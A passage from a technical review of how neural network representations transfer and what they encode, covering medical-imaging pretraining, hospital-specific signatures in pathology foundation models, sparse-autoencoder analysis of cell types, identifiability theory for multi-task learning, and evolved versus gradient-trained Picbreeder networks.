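| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.919 / 0.933 / 0.957 | 0.907 / 0.895 / 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | 0.664 / 0.635 / 0.795 | 0.576 / 0.607 / 0.824 |
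| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.796 / 0.794 / 0.800 | 0.740 / 0.734 / 0.792 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.948 / 0.959 / 0.960 | 0.921 / 0.916 / 0.962 |

The distance is a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. The scores are not comparable between rows because the datasets use different measures of accuracy.

In the table, pretraining adds 0.004 for ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, consistent with the findings of Raghu and colleagues. On skin lesions, the same network gains 0.131, none of it from the scale of the weights. DeiT-S gains 0.052 even on the X-rays, again with nothing from the scale. Matsoukas and colleagues concluded that the earlier result was correct but described a special case, a convolutional network learning from a large dataset that looks little like photographs. In other cases, most of the gain comes from reusing features.

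The five datasets can't fully separate the effects of dataset size and distance from ImageNet, since the two largest are also the two least like ImageNet. Raghu and colleagues' figures all come from retinal scans, so they show that size matters by itself. Pretraining improved ResNet-50 by 2.4 points with 5,000 training images, 1.5 with 10,000, 0.4 with 50,000 and 0.1 with 100,000.

Raghu and colleagues interpret the gain from pretraining at 5,000 images as a sign that ResNet-50 is too big for so little data. A smaller network did better when both were trained from scratch, scoring 93.6 percent against 92.2, and pretraining improved it by at most 0.3 points. But the pretrained ResNet-50 reached 94.6 percent, the best score of all, so starting from photographs was still worthwhile with 5,000 scans.

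### Surgical video and scarce labels

Newer medical systems often use foundation models trained on millions of unlabelled medical images, either from scratch or starting from a general image model. This training is self-supervised, meaning that the training targets come from the images themselves. For example, the model may have to predict a hidden part of an image from the rest. Maier (2026), in *Where More Labels Stop Helping*, describes SURGE, a surgical foundation model by Florian Stilz and colleagues. It starts from DINOv3, a general vision model, and continues training on more than 30 million frames of surgical video from 132 procedures.

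Stilz and colleagues froze the encoder, trained only a linear head for each task, and varied the number of labelled videos. Results varied widely between tasks, but across 15 benchmarks the larger version of SURGE averaged an F1 score of 72.2, against 63.6 for the best competing foundation model. (F1 combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of cases found, and is scored here out of 100.)

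With one labelled video, the model outlined the objects in prostate operations with a 76.7 percent overlap with the correct outlines, and seven more videos hardly changed that. Its performance at recognising the phases of a gastric bypass also levelled off after one video. Naming an instrument, its action and its target together, as in "grasper, retract, gallbladder", was much harder. On prostate operations, the model scored 20.3 out of 100 on this task with one labelled video and about 38 with fourteen. The model improved similarly slowly at judging whether a surgeon has exposed the structures around the gallbladder well enough to cut safely, a check that protects the bile duct.

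A linear head has limited capacity, so its performance might level off on any task. Stilz and colleagues therefore trained more of the encoder as well. Scores rose, by 15.5 points on one benchmark of instrument, action and target, but the curves kept their shape. The frozen features had therefore not contained everything the tasks needed in a form that a linear head could use. Maier points out that the hard tasks also have denser and more structured labels, so there is more to learn from each video. The study doesn't rule this out as an explanation for the difference between tasks.

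### Tumour slides from other hospitals

Pathology is now a major field for image foundation models. A laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, stains them pink and purple, and scans them. Software divides each scan into small patches, an encoder turns each patch into a vector, and a head combines the vectors into a diagnosis. Dyes, cutting and scanners differ between hospitals, so images of the same disease may look quite unlike those a model was trained on.

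Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, measured the effect on 14 types of soft tissue tumour. They trained heads on 835 slides that one English hospital had stained and scanned, and tested them on other slides from that hospital's laboratory and on 813 slides from 74 institutions, all digitised with the same make of scanner. The comparison network, a ResNet-50, had no pretraining on pathology images. The figures are accuracies averaged over the 14 diagnoses.

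| Model | Same laboratory | 74 institutions | Fall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI-v2 | 0.939 | 0.842 | 9.7 |
| TITAN | 0.932 | 0.869 | 6.3 |
| Virchow | 0.921 | 0.859 | 6.2 |
| Path Foundation | 0.911 | 0.736 | 17.5 |
| CONCH-v1.5 | 0.911 | 0.737 | 17.4 |
| PRISM | 0.882 | 0.811 | 7.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.821 | 0.466 | 35.5 |

Pretraining on pathology images helped more on unfamiliar slides than on familiar ones. UNI-v2 led ResNet-50 by about 12 points on slides from the same laboratory and by about 38 points on slides from outside it. The outside slides also came from different patients, so differences in staining may not explain the whole drop in performance on them.

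Chai and colleagues then added 121 outside slides to the training data. Accuracy on the other outside slides improved significantly for UNI-v2, Path Foundation, CONCH-v1.5 and ResNet-50, but not for Virchow, TITAN or PRISM. Only the heads of the foundation models had changed, so the encoders of the three that improved must already have held enough information to do better. Their old heads had been using parts of the representation that vary between laboratories.

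To isolate the scanner's effect, the researchers took eight slides for each diagnosis, all stained at one hospital, and scanned every slide on three machines. They trained a separate head on each machine's scans and tested all the heads on scans from one machine. CONCH-v1.5, Virchow, PRISM and ResNet-50 lost accuracy when the training scans came from a different machine than the test scans, while UNI-v2 and TITAN stayed highly accurate.

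### Hospital signatures in the features

In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, De Jong and colleagues (2025) found that the models' representations can be used to predict the hospital a patch came from more accurately than its tissue or cancer type. To compare models, they devised a robustness index. It takes the patches whose vectors lie closest to a given patch and compares how often they match its biology with how often they match its hospital. A score above 1 means that biology outweighs the hospital. Only one of the models scored above 1, and only slightly.

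In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) extended this to PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and found weaknesses in all 20 foundation models tested. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work, a linear probe identified the hospital with 88 to 98 percent accuracy. In a map of Phikon-v2's vectors, the main division is between two hospitals. In Virchow2's, it is between tumour and normal tissue, with a smaller division by hospital within each. The hospital signature can also be visible to the eye. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows patches from two centres in one of these datasets, and those from one centre are markedly more purple.

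Chai and colleagues had seen no grouping by staining laboratory in their maps of UNI-v2 and TITAN, though the UNI-v2 vectors did group by scanner. The findings are probably compatible, because a probe can detect patterns too weak to show up on a two-dimensional map. Fewer things also differed between laboratories in their study, since the slides for each tumour came from a single block of tissue, cut and scanned at one hospital.

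The probe results don't establish whether heads use the hospital signature, but other evidence suggests that they do. De Jong and colleagues found that errors in classifying cancers came from confusion with patches of other classes from the same hospital. In one of the PathoROB experiments, a model confidently labelled an obviously malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue.

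Such a shortcut can arise from how people collect the data. Suppose 90 percent of the tumour patches come from hospital A and 90 percent of the normal ones from hospital B. A head that recognises only the hospital is then right 90 percent of the time, without any information about cancer. The problem resembles the asthma rule in the pneumonia records but is harder to discover, because no column in a Phikon-v2 vector is labelled "hospital". To find the hospital signature, a researcher has to suspect it and know where each slide came from.

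Better models reduce the problem. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports PathoROB scores from 0.463 to 0.877, on a version of the index where 1 means full robustness, and a correlation of 0.69 between the score and the amount of training data. The number of weights seems to matter less. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, altered images in eleven realistic ways and found that medium-sized pathology models withstood the changes at least as well as larger ones.

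Engineers can also correct a finished model. Kömen and colleagues tried evening out the colours of the images and adjusting the vectors to remove differences between centres. Combining the two reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes a way to retrain the encoder itself. This raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and improved their performance on other benchmarks.

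Image features can reflect the patient as well as the hospital. Fournier, Haefliger and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic RNA-splicing archetypes in breast cancer*, clustered patches of invasive breast tumour by their vectors from six pathology encoders, hoping to find kinds of tumour tissue that recur across patients. In many patients, a single cluster dominated, which suggests that the vectors reflected whose tissue it was. When the researchers used the vectors to predict 131 measured properties of the patches, they found that the encoders represented colour and texture, which staining also changes, better than the shape of cell nuclei. Continuing to pretrain one of the encoders, UNI, on invasive tumour alone made the clusters more consistent between patients.

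### Which cells the encoders represent

Vilars, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *A Gene Informed Benchmark for BioScoring of Pathology Foundation Models*, tried to find out what biology the encoders contain, with a method that doesn't train on biological labels. They used sparse autoencoders, which researchers have applied widely to language models. A sparse autoencoder turns a vector x into a longer list z and then rebuilds x from it:

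z = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c), x̂ = W₂z + b

The list z is eight times as long as x, but TopK keeps only the largest entries, about 64 for each patch, and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ comes close to x. Ideally, each entry of z then stands for one property of the tissue, while each entry of x mixes several.

Vilars and colleagues trained these autoencoders on 1.29 million patches for eight pathology encoders and three general ones (DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP). They sorted the entries for each encoder into 3,000 groups, so that encoders with longer vectors would not have more chances to match by luck. To identify cells, they used a machine that records where each RNA molecule lies on the same slice of tissue. Three genes, for example, mark plasma cells. They mapped 52 kinds of cell, which they call cell identities, across 112,056 patches from 13 organs.

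For each identity s, they looked for the group g with the highest value of

Q = ρ(g, s) − 3U

where ρ is the correlation between the activity of the group and the map of the cells, and U is a penalty for following other cells as well. Suppose a group correlates at 0.5 with B cells, and the maps of B cells and T cells correlate at 0.6. Overlap alone would then give the group a correlation of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 with T cells. If the actual figure is 0.4, the excess of 0.1 goes into the penalty. Without it, the 52 identities shared only 34 to 43 different groups, because one group could match several kinds of cell that live side by side. With it, they matched 46 to 51.

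Every pathology encoder scored higher than every general one, averaging 0.299 to 0.371 compared with 0.214 to 0.232. The gap varied greatly by cell type. For the hormone-producing cells of the pancreas, the average correlation was 0.57 for pathology encoders and 0.09 for general ones. Both kinds of encoder did well on fat cells, T cells and ovarian cancer cells, so general image features are sometimes enough. No encoder had a group that followed mast cells or one type of natural killer cell, and even the pathology encoders averaged only 0.02 to 0.04 on these. The researchers suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect the vector of a patch 120 micrometres wide.

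Vilars and colleagues checked the method against probes trained with labels, on the 27 identities that appeared in at least two slices. The two methods ranked the encoders in nearly the same order, but the probes correlated more strongly with the cells, averaging 0.33 to 0.54 against 0.21 to 0.37. A probe can combine many directions in the vector, so an encoder may hold more information about a kind of cell than any single group captures. The comparison probably understates the probes' advantage, because the researchers tested each probe on a slice it had not trained on, but picked the best of 3,000 groups on the same slices they used to score it.

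Vilars and colleagues did not remove any group to see whether a diagnosis changed, so it is unknown whether a head trained to diagnose cancer would use these groups. The groups' names also depend on the researchers' choices. Marker genes for mesothelial cells, which line body cavities, gave the same map as those for ovarian cancer cells, and the researchers kept only the cancer label.

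## What shared training can recover when the hidden factors are known

Vilars and colleagues had to infer from marker genes which cells a pathology encoder tracks, because nobody has a full list of the properties that a tissue slide contains. Researchers can avoid this problem with synthetic data. They choose a few latent factors, underlying variables such as an object's size and colour, and generate both the inputs and the tasks from them. They can then compare what a network has learned with those factors. For artificial problems like these, they can also prove how much less data shared training needs and when a network has to represent the factors separately.

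### How many examples sharing saves

Suppose each input x is a list of d numbers, and the answers to all tasks depend on the same k weighted sums of those numbers, with k much smaller than d. For task t,

y = wₜ · (Bᵀx) + noise

B is a d × k matrix of weights that all tasks share, so it acts as the encoder. The head for task t is wₜ, a list of k weights. There are T source tasks with n examples each and a target task with m examples. A program fits B and all the source heads together, then freezes B and fits a new head to the target examples.

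Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, showed that the error on the target task is then at most of the order of

σ² × (dk/(nT) + k/m)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The error is the average squared gap between the learned predictions and the best possible ones, and "of the order of" leaves out constants and a logarithm. Learning the target task from scratch gives σ² × d/m.

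Each fraction is the number of unknown weights divided by the number of examples that help to estimate them. The encoder has dk weights, and all nT source examples help to estimate them. The new head has only k weights, so m target examples give a much more accurate estimate than they would with d weights to find.

If d = 1,000, k = 10, T = 100, n = 5,000 and m = 50, the first fraction is 10,000/500,000 = 0.02 and the second is 10/50 = 0.2, for a total of 0.22. The formula for training from scratch gives 1,000/50 = 20, which means failure, since 50 examples can't determine 1,000 weights. Reaching 0.22 from scratch would take about 4,500 target examples. Because the formula omits constants, these numbers show the scale of the saving but don't predict the actual error.

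The result requires all the tasks, including the target, to share the same B. The source inputs must also vary in every direction in which the target inputs vary. The source heads must cover all k directions about evenly, which takes at least 2k tasks. The target head must not favour one direction on average, though dropping this condition makes the bound at most k times larger. Lastly, m must be well above k, and n well above d. With only 500 examples per source task, the theorem would not apply, even though the formula would still give a reasonable-looking 0.4.

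The condition on n is strong, because a source task with more examples than weights could be learned without any sharing. *Provable Meta-Learning of Linear Representations* (Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan, 2020) removes this condition when the inputs are normally distributed and uncorrelated, with equal variances. Its method weights each source input by the square of its answer and finds the k directions in which the weighted inputs vary most. Pooling the tasks makes it possible to detect the directions that affect the answers, even if no single task has enough data to be learned by itself. With N source examples in total, the error is of the order of dk²/N + k/m. For 1,000 tasks with 500 examples each, that is 0.2 + 0.2. The extra factor of k arises because the guarantee covers any target task, not just an average one.

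The theory is older than these results. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) traces it to Baxter's 2000 analysis, which treated tasks as random draws from a common environment. Maurer and colleagues (2016) used the same assumption and obtained an error of order 1/√T + 1/√m. With T = 100 source tasks, the first term is 0.1 however many examples each task has, because more examples don't enlarge the sample of tasks. Maurer and colleagues also showed that random sampling alone can't guarantee anything better. Du and colleagues got past this limit by assuming that the source tasks cover the target.

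Tripuraneni and colleagues then extended the result to nonlinear encoders and heads in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020). Learning the encoder from T diverse tasks takes a number of examples proportional to C(H) + T × C(F), where C(H) measures the complexity of the possible encoders and C(F) measures that of the possible heads. Learning a new task then takes a number of examples proportional to C(F) alone.

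Diversity matters because training can't learn a feature from the source data if no source task uses it. If the heads in the example used only nine of the ten directions, any other direction could replace the tenth without changing any source prediction. Even when the heads use all ten, Tripuraneni and colleagues recover only the ten-dimensional space that the directions span, not the individual directions.

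### Why task scores cannot fix the axes

Let h be the representation of an input and R any invertible k × k matrix. Replace h by Rh, and replace every head w by (R⁻¹)ᵀw. Then

((R⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Rh) = wᵀR⁻¹Rh = w · h

so every prediction stays the same for every task and every input.

A network might have two units, one equal to an object's size and the other to its colour on a numerical scale. Rotating this representation by 45 degrees gives a second network, whose units are (size − colour)/√2 and (size + colour)/√2. For an object of size 3 and colour 1, the first network's units are 3 and 1, and the second network's are √2 and 2√2.

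| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (3, 1) | (1.41, 2.83) |
| Size head | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Colour head | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Predicted size and colour | 3 and 1 | 3 and 1 |
| Prediction with the first unit set to zero | 0 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

A person could label the original network's units "size" and "colour", but neither unit of the rotated network has a simple name, and switching off its first unit changes both answers. Networks with the same score can therefore behave differently when someone edits them or uses them for something else.

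Adding more tasks of this kind doesn't help, because each new head can compensate for the rotation. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) proved that a head fitted to h by maximum likelihood, the standard method, makes exactly the same predictions as one fitted to Rh on the same examples, however few there are. Frozen transfer with an ordinary linear head can therefore work equally well whether or not the individual axes are meaningful.

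Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025) point out in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* that the same freedom exists in large pretrained networks. Wherever a layer multiplies a representation Z by a matrix of weights A, you can replace Z by QZ and A by AQ⁻¹ without changing the output. But some methods of analysis depend on the axes. Suppose a patient's risk equals size² + colour, where size and colour describe a tumour. This is a sum of separate curves, like the additive model for pneumonia. In the rotated units u and v, size is (u + v)/√2, so size² is (u² + 2uv + v²)/2. The product uv can't be split into a curve for u plus a curve for v.

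Schulte and colleagues proved that almost every invertible linear change of the features destroys additivity. Such a change also destroys sparsity, so a formula that used only a few features will now use all of them. Fitting an additive model to a network's hidden units instead of its pixels would therefore produce curves over axes that nothing in training favored.

A representation is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it, up to a stated class of changes. In the linear problems above, good predictions identify it only up to an invertible linear change. Narrowing this down requires an extra restriction on the heads, the tasks or the network. A penalty on the squares of a head's weights isn't enough, because rotating the representation leaves the sum of squares the same. For example, a 45-degree rotation can change the weights from (1, 0) to about (0.707, 0.707).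 The sum of their squares is still 1, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to about 1.41.

### Heads that may use only a few features

Lachapelle and colleagues used this difference. They assumed each task depends on only some of the factors, and they allowed each head no more nonzero weights than the true formula has. Predicting size takes one weight in the original network and two in the rotated one, so a limit of one rules out the rotated network. They proved that with unlimited tasks and data, the best representation under such limits matches the true factors one to one, apart from order and scale.

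The tasks must vary in two ways. First, for every factor, there must be tasks that ignore it and together use all the others. If the factors are size, colour and position, tasks on each pair are enough, so no task needs to isolate a factor. Second, tasks that use the same factors must combine them in many different proportions. If every task were a plain sum, a network could store size + colour, colour + position and size + position as its three features. Each head would then need only one weight, and the limits would not rule out these mixed features.

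In practice, nobody knows how many weights each head should have, so Lachapelle and colleagues penalised the absolute weights in their experiments and tried several penalty strengths. They used 3D Shapes, a collection of computer-drawn pictures with known factors, and made each task a random weighted sum of a few factors. At some strengths the learned features matched the factors closely, even when the factors were strongly correlated. A comparison method, which penalised squared weights and then separated the features by statistical independence, did much worse under strong correlation.

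They measured success with MCC, which pairs each feature with a factor and averages the correlations. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Guards the Guardians?* that MCC can reach 0.97 for thoroughly mixed features if the factors are correlated. Correlated factors may have inflated the scores here, but they would have inflated the rival method's scores too, so the comparison between the two methods probably stands.

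The strength of the penalty is harder to choose on real data. Researchers normally choose such a setting by testing on held-out examples, but they can't tell from a held-out score whether the axes are right. Lachapelle and colleagues left this problem open. They also tried sparse heads on *mini*ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs with no known factors, and found no loss of accuracy at around 30 percent sparsity. The heads could therefore do without some features, but this doesn't show that the features they kept correspond to anything a person would name.

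Separated features can also reduce the amount of target data needed. In a simulation where only 5 percent of the features mattered, a sparse head learned better from separated features than from mixed ones when examples were very scarce. The difference disappeared with more examples.

### Many noisy yes-or-no questions

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) puts no limit on the heads. Each trial has a hidden point whose coordinates are the factors, such as size and colour. A fixed random network scrambles a series of noisy measurements of the point. A second network receives the scrambled measurements and answers several yes-or-no questions, each about which side of a straight line the point is on.

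They proved that an optimal network, one that gives the correct probability of a yes for every question, must encode the best available estimate of the hidden point. This holds when there are at least as many questions as factors, the lines differ enough in direction to cover all the factors, and the measurements are noisy. If the output units use a standard S-shaped function, a linear decoder can read the estimate, at least approximately.

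Noise is necessary because it makes each answer a probability that depends on the distance from the line. Without noise, the correct answer is yes or no, however far away the line is. If a single measurement has a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 20 has one of 0.2/√20, or about 0.045. A probability of 84 percent then places the estimate about 0.045 beyond the line, since 84 percent of a normal distribution lies below one standard deviation above its mean. Two such distances can determine both factors. If one question implies that size is 0.05 and another that size plus colour is 0.08, colour must be 0.03.

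The experiments agreed with this account. Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their state with each new measurement, on two factors. They then froze the networks and trained a linear decoder on hidden points from three quarters of the possible range. On the remaining quarter, the decoder had a median r² of 0.96 across five networks, where 1 is perfect. Decoders trained on the whole range reached 0.97. The networks' own training had covered all four quarters, so the test shows that they encode size and colour in the same way throughout the range, but not that they can handle inputs outside it.

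Decoding was poor when there were fewer questions than factors and improved once there were at least as many. With small GPT-2-type transformers, decoding was almost perfect from that point on. More noise during training also made the decoders generalise better, although the networks answered fewer of their training questions correctly.

Single units still responded to both factors. The theorem allows this, since a linear decoder can undo any rotation. Vafidis and colleagues give a formula for computing the hidden point from a network's state without training a decoder. But the formula requires the position of every line in terms of the factors, so only someone who already knows the factors can use it.

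### Groups of units with a single winner

*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) puts the restriction on the network. The factors are categories, such as red, green and blue. Just before the output, the network has a bottleneck made of groups of units. In each group, the unit with the largest value outputs 1 and the others output 0. Rotating the representation by 45 degrees would require values such as 0.71, which these units can't produce.

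Gutheil and colleagues proved that, if the network predicts perfectly, each group of units in the bottleneck represents one factor and each unit in the group represents one of that factor's categories. Only the order of the factors and of the categories within them is not determined. The proof requires the bottleneck to have one group per factor and one unit per category. In each task, each category must add a fixed amount to the log odds being predicted. There must also be enough different tasks to determine these amounts, which in the theory means at least as many tasks as there are categories in total.

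Training such a network is difficult because a small change to a weight usually leaves the winner unchanged, and so doesn't indicate which direction to adjust the weight. With five factors of five categories each and 30 tasks, three of five runs predicted perfectly, and all three recovered the factors. With 20 tasks, three of five runs succeeded, although the theory requires 25. With fewer than 20, no run predicted perfectly.

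The researchers also tried a bottleneck that didn't match the factors, with five groups of ten units for factors with three to nine categories. Four of five runs predicted perfectly and recovered the factors, with several units sharing a category. The fifth recovered 28 of the 30 categories, but used spare units in one group to store information about another group's factor. Gutheil and colleagues expect this to happen more often as the groups get larger.

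On pictures of simple shapes that varied in shape, colour and position, three of five runs recovered all 29 categories, and the other two recovered 26 and 28. Training here required an added penalty on the absolute values of the weights, because the categories came out less cleanly without it.

They then used 1,000 examples to train a small network on top of the bottleneck for a new task, and tested it on pairs of categories missing from those examples. Its AUC was above 0.999, compared with 0.938 for a network trained directly on the pictures. This is a large gain, but the second network had not been trained on the 50 earlier tasks. A fairer test of the bottleneck would compare it with an ordinary encoder trained on the same 50 tasks.

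### Ordinary multi-task networks

All three proofs assume perfect training, and two also rely on an unusual head or bottleneck. In *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021) asked whether factors separate in a plain shared encoder. For each of three image collections with known factors, they created ten tasks by feeding the factors into random networks. They trained one encoder with ten heads on all ten tasks together, and ten other networks on one task each.

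On several standard measures of how well features match single factors, the shared encoder usually scored higher than the single-task networks, and its lead over even the best of them was almost always more than one standard deviation. A network with a single head and ten outputs scored between the two, so both the number of targets and the separate heads seem to help. Decoders trained to redraw the pictures succeeded with the shared encoder's representation and did badly with those of the single-task networks. The shared encoder had therefore kept more information about the factors, as expected if each task needs only part of it.

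These measures have flaws. Joshi and colleagues found that an encoder that has lost nine of ten factors can still get a perfect score on the disentanglement part of one measure, DCI. That flaw would, if anything, have favoured the single-task networks, so it is unlikely to explain the result. But a higher score doesn't mean the factors are completely separated. The heads in this study were also nonlinear, which gives a network more ways to store the factors than the rotations above.

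Maziarka and colleagues also tested whether separated features improve performance on the tasks. They trained heads on encoders that had been trained with other methods that encourage separation, and the results varied across image datasets.

### Comparing retrained models

Researchers have no list of true factors to check a large model against, but they can train the same model twice and compare the results. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties that earlier work often treated as one. A model is statistically identifiable if every successful training run leads to the same representation, up to a simple change. It is structurally identifiable if that representation also matches the factors that produced the data.

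In 2021, Roeder and colleagues showed that GPT-type language models trained perfectly on unlimited data always learn the same last-layer representation, up to an invertible linear transformation. Nelson and colleagues extended this result to earlier layers and other kinds of model, where the representations from two training runs should approximately match after a rotation, reflection or shift. The match is closer when the later layers don't stretch or compress distances much, which is hard to check in a real network.

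To test the theory, they compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. They measured error as the average distance between the two copies' vectors, divided by the width of the representation space. Matching units one to one gave an error of 0.219. The best rotation reduced it to 0.150, and the best linear map to 0.131. For two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier, the corresponding errors were 0.382, 0.206 and 0.175. Both pairs therefore match much better after a rotation or linear map than unit by unit, as the rotation argument would suggest. But a good part of the mismatch remains, and real training is imperfect and limited.

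Nelson and colleagues then tried to determine the axes with independent component analysis, or ICA. A mixture of independent variables tends to have a distribution closer to a bell curve than each variable does alone, so ICA searches for the rotation that makes the distributions along the axes least like bell curves. ICA closed 25 percent of the gap between the best one-to-one matching and the best rotation when they applied it to each Pythia copy separately. For ResNet-18, it closed 40 percent.

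They also used ICA on OpenPhenom, a model trained to fill in hidden parts of microscope images of cells. Images from different experimental plates differ for technical reasons, so the test used plates held out of training. The task was to detect whether a particular gene had been disrupted. For the gene MTOR, the AUC was 0.663 with the original features, 0.690 after rescaling them to be uncorrelated, and 0.705 after adding ICA. Replacing ICA with a random rotation gave 0.679. The choice of axes mattered because the classifier consisted of decision trees, which split on one feature at a time. A plain linear head would have performed the same with any of these feature sets.

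ICA can't work if the factors follow normal distributions, because independent normal variables with equal variances form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) address this by looking at which observed variables each factor affects. If position affects some variables and colour affects others, a 45-degree mixture of the two affects both sets. Their method therefore looks for the rotation with the fewest links between features and observed variables. They proved that it recovers the factors up to order and sign if the representation is already right up to a rotation, no two factors affect exactly the same set of variables, and the effects don't happen to cancel.

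The second condition is weaker than earlier ones of its type, but it can still fail in a simple case. For example, if the observed variables are pixels and an object can appear anywhere in the picture, its size and colour can each affect every pixel.

### Counting and naming the factors

The proofs about separating factors assume that the number of factors is known, but nobody knows it for a pretrained model, and there may be no single right number. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage is current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network with features for just temperature and current keeps all the information, and so does one with features for all four. Which description is better depends on its intended use, which can't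 be determined from the representation.

We also can't directly check whether a real model's training tasks cover its factors, because that would require a list of the factors. Du and colleagues note that the classes in a single classification problem can act as separate tasks, so ImageNet's 1,000 classes may provide considerable variety. But a label such as "lynx" doesn't depend on where the animal is in the picture, so these theorems don't guarantee that training on ImageNet preserves position. They don't imply that position is lost either, and the networks that Ravichander and colleagues trained encoded tense even when no answer depended on it.

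Vafidis and colleagues suggest that richer tasks lead to finer factors, and that varied tasks may explain why language models encode concepts people recognise. This is plausible, but their theorem concerns optimal networks and questions with simple boundaries between yes and no, and it is unclear how closely next-word prediction fits that description.

Reading a factor with a linear probe doesn't make that factor explicit in the representation, because the factor's name comes from the labels used to train the probe. A probe for size would do equally well on the original and rotated networks in the table, so a high r² doesn't show that size has its own axis.

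Separate axes would make the factors easier to name, but people would still have to name them. Gutheil and colleagues could tell which unit stood for which colour because they had generated the pictures and knew the colours. If a network trained on tissue slides had the same kind of bottleneck, a pathologist would have to look through the patches that activated each unit and decide what they had in common.

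## Networks with equal scores and different internal representations

Rotating a network's representation changes the axes but not the network's predictions, so two networks can have the same score and units that don't match. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) describe a difference that a rotation probably can't explain. One network may compute a regularity in its data, such as the symmetry of a face, once and use it everywhere, while another may produce the same output from separate computations that happen to agree. The "optimism" is the belief that better performance implies better internal representations. They tested it on networks small enough for a person to see what every unit does.

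### Two networks that draw one skull

The networks generated images for Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing which ones should have offspring. Each image had its own network, which took the horizontal and vertical position of a point, its distance from the centre and a constant, and returned the point's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every point produced the image. A user saw 15 images at a time and picked one or more parents. The program then made the next 15 by randomly altering the parents' weights and sometimes adding units or connections. The site set no target, and in the line that led to the skull, the images first became symmetrical, then came to resemble a face, and only later turned into a skull.

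Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a second network of the same shape, starting from random weights, to produce the same skull image. They used gradient descent, the standard method of changing all the weights a little at each step to reduce the error. After 100,000 steps, the two networks' images looked identical.

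Every possible input to these networks is a point in the image, so one can draw the activation of any hidden unit as an image. In the evolved network, these images are symmetrical from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 units show a new pattern, and the rest carry earlier patterns forward. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches and fine ripples that look little like a skull, and the left and right sides match only in the final layer.

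Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network computes the two sides of the skull separately instead of computing one pattern and using it twice. It is entangled because properties that should vary independently share weights, so changing one disturbs another.

To compare the networks' internal representations, the researchers changed one weight at a time and redrew the image. In the evolved skull network, one weight changes the height of the mouth and another makes the skull wink, and the image remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the image in ways that have no obvious meaning. Similarly, one weight in the evolved apple network changes the stem's angle, while in the trained network the weights that change the apple's size also alter its stem. The published figures show examples chosen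 to present both networks at their best, but the researchers also released the complete set.

### Objections to the comparison

The trained network probably doesn't contain the same orderly features along other axes, though nobody can try every rotation. Kumar and colleagues redrew its activations along the directions in which they varied most, which made the images only slightly more orderly. They also altered the weights along random directions, which is equivalent to rotating the features at random and then changing one weight. The evolved network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its shape. Networks with a more conventional type of unit were fractured too.

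The choice of test is harder to defend, because changing one weight and looking at the image is nearly the same procedure as breeding. Breeding alters weights at random and people keep the results they like, so a network whose image was ruined by small changes would have left few descendants. The trained network had a single image to copy, and its training error did not depend on the images that altered weights would produce.

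Kumar and colleagues partly accept this, since they attribute the order in the evolved networks to the way people searched. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had significantly more units and connections than the originals. Having a fixed target may therefore matter more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

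Gradient descent can also produce a partly orderly network. Kumar and colleagues tried to train the skull network's original sparse wiring from random weights, but all three attempts got stuck. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring in its layered form, drew the other weights at random and obtained partly symmetrical features. They also started from a fully connected network, repeatedly removed one of any two units with very similar images, and retrained the rest. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more regular.

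To measure the effect, Do and colleagues changed each remaining weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed a skull. The score is the fraction of weights for which the answer was yes. Three standard methods of removing weights scored 0 at the same network size, while their method scored at least 0.05 on the skull and higher with better optimisers. The scores peaked at a number of layers that differed between images. One weakness of the measure is that a weight that hardly affects the image also counts towards the score.

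### Training for regular activations

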